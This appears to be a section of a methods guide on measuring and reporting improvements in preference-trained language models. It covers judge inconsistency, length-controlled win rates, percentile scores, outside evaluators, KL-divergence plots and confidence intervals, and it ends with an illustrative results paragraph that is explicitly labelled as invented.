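A judge may prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. Xu and colleagues looked for such inconsistencies among groups of three models on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were inconsistent on 4% to 8% of prompts, depending on the models compared, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21% to 23%. A judge that decided each pair by flipping a coin would be inconsistent 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was little more consistent than guessing.

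Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models after averaging over all prompts and both orders. The rankings still changed with the baseline because the sizes of the win rates were inconsistent with one another. Comparing every pair of models and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 82.1% to 86.3%.

Cycles are a good reason not to infer the result for A against C from their separate results against B. A direct comparison of A with C remains valid whatever happens with B. Going back to reward scores would not help, because they can't represent a cycle.

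### Correcting for length

AlpacaEval's judge prefers long answers, and Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) show in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how easily someone could exploit this. They told GPT-4 Turbo either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Against the model's ordinary answers, the concise answers had a win rate of 22.9% and the detailed ones 64.3%.

Their remedy is to estimate what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference as

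σ(model term + length term + prompt term).

The model term represents the overall quality difference between the two models, and the prompt term represents how that difference varies with prompt difficulty. The length term is a fitted coefficient times tanh(d), where d is the difference in length divided by its standard deviation. Because tanh flattens out, each extra sentence matters less than the last. Setting the length term to 0 and averaging the predictions gives the length-controlled win rate.

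Suppose the model term is 0.2, the length coefficient is 1 and the prompt term is 0. If the new model's responses are one standard deviation longer, the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, and the predicted win rate is σ(0.96), or 72%. Without the length term it is σ(0.2), or 55%.

In the test with GPT-4 Turbo, this correction narrowed the range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. A small penalty on the length coefficient discourages cutting answers short on prompts where the model does badly so that the correction treats their low scores as an effect of length.

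The length correction is unreliable when one model's responses are nearly always longer, because few comparisons can then separate the effect of length from that of quality. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) suggests that this affected one of its own results, for a model whose answers had grown by an average of 1,883 characters. It proposes also prompting such models for shorter answers. If a method's extra sentences contain useful information, the correction may remove some of the real improvement along with the judge's bias, so it is best to report the ordinary and length-controlled win rates together.

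Judges also differ in their length bias. *Judging the Judges* found that three of its five judges preferred padded responses, one preferred shorter ones and one was nearly neutral. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found a length-related bias in all five of its 2026 judges. *Judging the Judges* advises researchers to test the judge they use rather than assume the direction of its bias.

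### How much better the responses are

A method can have a 60% win rate by winning narrowly, yet lose the other 40% of comparisons badly. One remedy is to ask judges how strong each preference is. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had judges choose among five verdicts, from a clear loss to a clear win. When the statistical test used these strengths, detecting a small difference took 930 prompts instead of 1,143.

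In one evaluation, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues made winning harder by counting a response as helpful only if it scored above the 85th percentile of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt, and as harmless only if it scored above the 95th. The starting policy would therefore win only about 15% of the time on helpfulness and 5% on harmlessness, which leaves more room to distinguish good methods from very good ones.

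Reward differences can also show the size of an improvement if readers know how much the baseline's scores vary. A difference of 0.5 is large if the baseline's responses to a prompt usually score within 0.2 of one another, but small if they usually differ by 3. The most useful measure of this variation is the standard deviation among several baseline responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. A standard deviation across the whole test set would also include differences between the prompts' arbitrary offsets.

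### Scores as percentiles

A reward score can be converted into a win rate by comparing it with the scores of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025) replaces a response's raw score with the share of those responses that it beats, counting ties as half. A response that scores higher than 93 of 100 gets a new score of 0.93. The paper calls this calibration, but it has nothing to do with whether predicted probabilities match people's choices.

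Like a win rate based on the sign of the reward difference, the new score stays the same under any increasing transformation of the reward. The starting policy's responses average 0.5 by construction, and a new policy's average is exactly its win rate against the starting policy, as judged by the reward model. Zero also has a definite meaning, since a response that scores 0 beats none of the starting policy's responses.

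In the Paris example, the longer answer beats half of the starting policy's responses and ties with the other half, so its new score is 0.75. The shorter answer gets 0.25. The trained policy averages 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. This is higher than the 61% win rate predicted for human judges because the new score counts every comparison between the two answers as a win for the longer one, although only 77% of people would choose it.

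Researchers have to estimate the percentile from a limited number of responses. Balashankar and colleagues used 100 per prompt. A bound in their paper implies that, with 95% probability, every estimate for a given prompt is then within 0.14 of the true value. Getting within 0.05 would take about 740 responses per prompt, but errors on individual prompts largely cancel in an average over many prompts.

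Percentile scores, which measure the fraction of sampled responses that a response beats according to the reward model, were designed for training rather than for reporting results. At a given KL divergence, policies trained on these scores had higher win rates for helpfulness and harmlessness than policies trained with the other methods tested, and about the same win rates for summarization. Reporting the average percentile is a natural extension, but it has two drawbacks. Every response that beats all the sampled ones gets a score of 1, however much better it is. And if the reward model overrates long answers, they will have high percentiles too.

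### Evidence from outside the reward model

A policy's win rate under the reward model that trained it is weak evidence of its quality, since best-of-16 wins about 94% of such comparisons even if the reward model is useless. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues therefore trained a second, larger reward model and used it only for evaluation, to check whether a policy had exploited the first. They trained both on the same preference dataset, however, so the two may share some errors. They also prompted a general language model to judge the responses.

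A reward model built from a different language model and trained on other people's comparisons is more independent, but it still only estimates human preferences. Balashankar and colleagues' evaluator matched people's choices 76% to 78% of the time, about as often as people agree with one another on those tasks.

Human comparisons avoid this problem, and tests with checkable answers don't need a judge. Frick and colleagues built such tests from five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and following instructions. For each prompt, a reward model chooses the best of K responses, and a program checks whether the chosen one is correct. Plotting accuracy against K, from 1 to 32, shows whether choosing from more responses keeps improving accuracy. Schweisthal and colleagues drew a similar plot for three language models on 1,319 school mathematics problems. They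 put the reward score on a second axis, so readers can see where accuracy starts to fall while the score still rises.

For trained policies, the corresponding plot has KL divergence on the horizontal axis and reward or win rate on the vertical. Wang, Nagpal et al. and Balashankar et al. both made such plots by training policies with several KL penalty strengths. The plots make comparisons between methods fairer. Suppose method A raises the reward by 0.8 at a KL divergence of 4, and method B raises it by 1.0 at 16 but only 0.7 at 4. If a paper reported only one policy from each method, B could look better just because its policy had moved further from the starting policy.

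The plot can also show over-optimization if its vertical axis shows an outside evaluator's judgments. In experiments by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, policies trained on the sum of raw helpfulness and harmlessness rewards got worse by this measure at high KL divergence.

### Intervals over prompts and training runs

Detecting small differences between models takes large test sets. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many comparisons, not counting ties, give an 80% chance of detecting that one model is better than another. The number is 153 if the better model's true win rate is 60%, and 617 if it is 55%. Reports should therefore give confidence intervals for both win rates and reward differences.

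A confidence interval computed over prompts describes one trained policy, though, and another run of the same training method may produce a better or worse one. Suppose three runs have win rates of 55%, 61% and 64%. They average 60%, but the 95% confidence interval for the method's average win rate is about 49% to 71%, however many prompts the researchers used.

Zhang and Ranganath's experiments suggest that luck in training matters. They used reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model and four strengths of KL penalty. From the weakest penalty to the strongest, the win rates were 70%, 64%, 69% and 55%. The second-weakest penalty did worse than the next stronger one, although in theory a weaker penalty should allow a higher win rate. Across all their experiments, the success of the optimization predicted the win rate better than the version of the training objective did.

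### Several measures side by side

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* reports enough measures to compare them. Its method, AAD, looks at the tokens to which a preference-trained language model gives a fairly high probability and picks the one whose probability the preference training raised most. The table shows results for a model with 3 billion parameters, on which AAD had a mean reward of 13.71. The percentage gains are calculated from the published means. For the last column, 40 people made 502 comparisons.

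| Baseline | Mean reward | Percentage gain of AAD | AAD's win rate by reward model | By GPT-4 | By people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding before preference training | 7.93 | 73% | 74% | 77% | 71.7% |
| Greedy decoding after preference training | 8.45 | 62% | 72% | 76% | 58.7% |
| Best-of-2 | 9.04 | 52% | 74% | 75% | 73.5% |
| EFT, a related decoding method | 10.03 | 37% | 68% | 73% | 70.8% |

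AAD beats every baseline on all the measures, which is strong evidence that it is better, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. Its percentage gain in reward model score is smallest over EFT, yet people preferred AAD to EFT about 71% of the time. Its gain over greedy decoding after preference training is 62%, but people preferred AAD in only 59% of those comparisons. Each human win rate could be off by 8 points or more, so the order of the baselines is uncertain.

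In another of the paper's tests, even which method looks better depends on the measure. With a model of 0.6 billion parameters and a different reward model, AAD raised the mean reward from 0.09 to 1.68 compared with greedy decoding after preference training, a gain of 1,767%. AAD's win rate was 84% when judged by the reward model but only 44% when judged by GPT-4. The reward model's win rate would have misled readers almost as badly as the percentage gain, so the outside judge was essential.

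### Which recommendations have explicit support

An explicit rejection of percentage gains in reward is hard to find in the research literature. The closest is Wang, Nagpal and colleagues' statement that only reward differences can be read as log-odds and that preference data leave the offset C(x) undetermined. The case against percentages follows directly from this, but they don't draw that conclusion themselves. Support for the alternatives also varies:

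| What to report | Support |
|---|---|
| Win rate against a natural opponent | Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend it outright. Zhang and Ranganath's theorem supports win rate in general. |
| Wins, ties and losses separately | Inferred from the conflicting ways of counting ties |
| Verdicts from both orders | Xu and colleagues recommend swapping the order. Reporting how often the verdict changes is an inference. |
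| Length-controlled win rate | Dubois and colleagues propose it. Reporting it beside the ordinary win rate is an inference. |
| Mean rewards and their difference | *Alignment-Aware Decoding* reports the means. The preference for differences follows from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues' argument. |
| Spread of the baseline's scores | Inferred from the arbitrary unit of reward scores |
| Reward or win rate against KL divergence | Wang, Nagpal and colleagues and Balashankar and colleagues do this but don't present it as a rule. |
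| A separate evaluator | The same two papers use one, and Wang, Nagpal and colleagues explain why. |
| Human comparisons and task benchmarks | Frick and colleagues argue that a reward model's ultimate test is the quality of the policy it produces, and use both kinds of evidence. |
| Intervals over prompts | Don-Yehiya and colleagues' calculations show the need for large samples. Reporting an interval is an inference from them. |
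| Several training runs | Zhang and Ranganath suggest multiple seeds to improve training. Reporting the variation between runs is an inference. |

Few papers can report every measure in the table. The most valuable addition to a reward score is a comparison of outputs by people or by a judge that was not used in training, because further analysis of the score cannot replace it.

### A headline rewritten

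Suppose an abstract claims: "Our method improves average reward by 45% over the baseline." With invented results, a better sentence for the abstract would be: "People preferred our method's responses in 49% of comparisons and the baseline's in 36%, with 15% ties." The results section could then give the full account:

> On 600 test prompts, people preferred our policy's response 49% of the time and that of the policy we started from (the baseline) 36% of the time, and called the rest ties. Counting a tie as half a win, our win rate is 56.5% (95% interval: 53% to 60%). On 1,000 test prompts, the mean score from the reward model used in training rose from 1.20 to 1.74, a difference of 0.54 (0.46 to 0.62). The baseline's scores for responses to the same prompt have an average standard deviation of 1.1. Our policy's KL divergence from the baseline is 6, and we plot reward and win rate for policies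 with divergences from 1 to 20. A second reward model, built from a different language model and trained on different comparisons, scored our response higher on 58% of prompts. Our responses are longer, averaging 260 tokens against 210. With a language model as the judge and each pair shown in both orders, our win rate was 60%, or 54% after correction for length. Changing the order changed the verdict on 12% of prompts. On 500 mathematics problems, accuracy went from 61% to 60%, which could easily be chance. We trained the policy three times with different random seeds and pooled the results. The reward differences were 0.48, 0.54 and 0.60. The intervals above reflect the choice of prompts but not the variation between runs.
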